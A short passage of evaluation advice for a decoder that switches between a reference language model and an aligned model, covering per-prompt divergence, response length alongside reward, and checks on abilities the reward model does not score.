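Divergence needs to be measured for each prompt, on text the decoder generated. A few responses per prompt are enough to find the prompts with the largest total divergence. Reading those responses is often more informative than looking at the average, because they may contain a useful refusal, a memorised passage or just a different layout.

Response length should be reported in the same table as reward and divergence, because it affects both. A sudden change in length between neighbouring settings is also a warning sign that the reference model is not ending responses as the aligned model would.

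Finally, the decoder and both original models should be tested on abilities that the reward model doesn't score, such as arithmetic, programming or a second language, with prompts unlike those in the tuning set. If the decoder scores below both models, the switching is probably the cause, and a different $t$ or $b$ might fix the problem without retraining either model.
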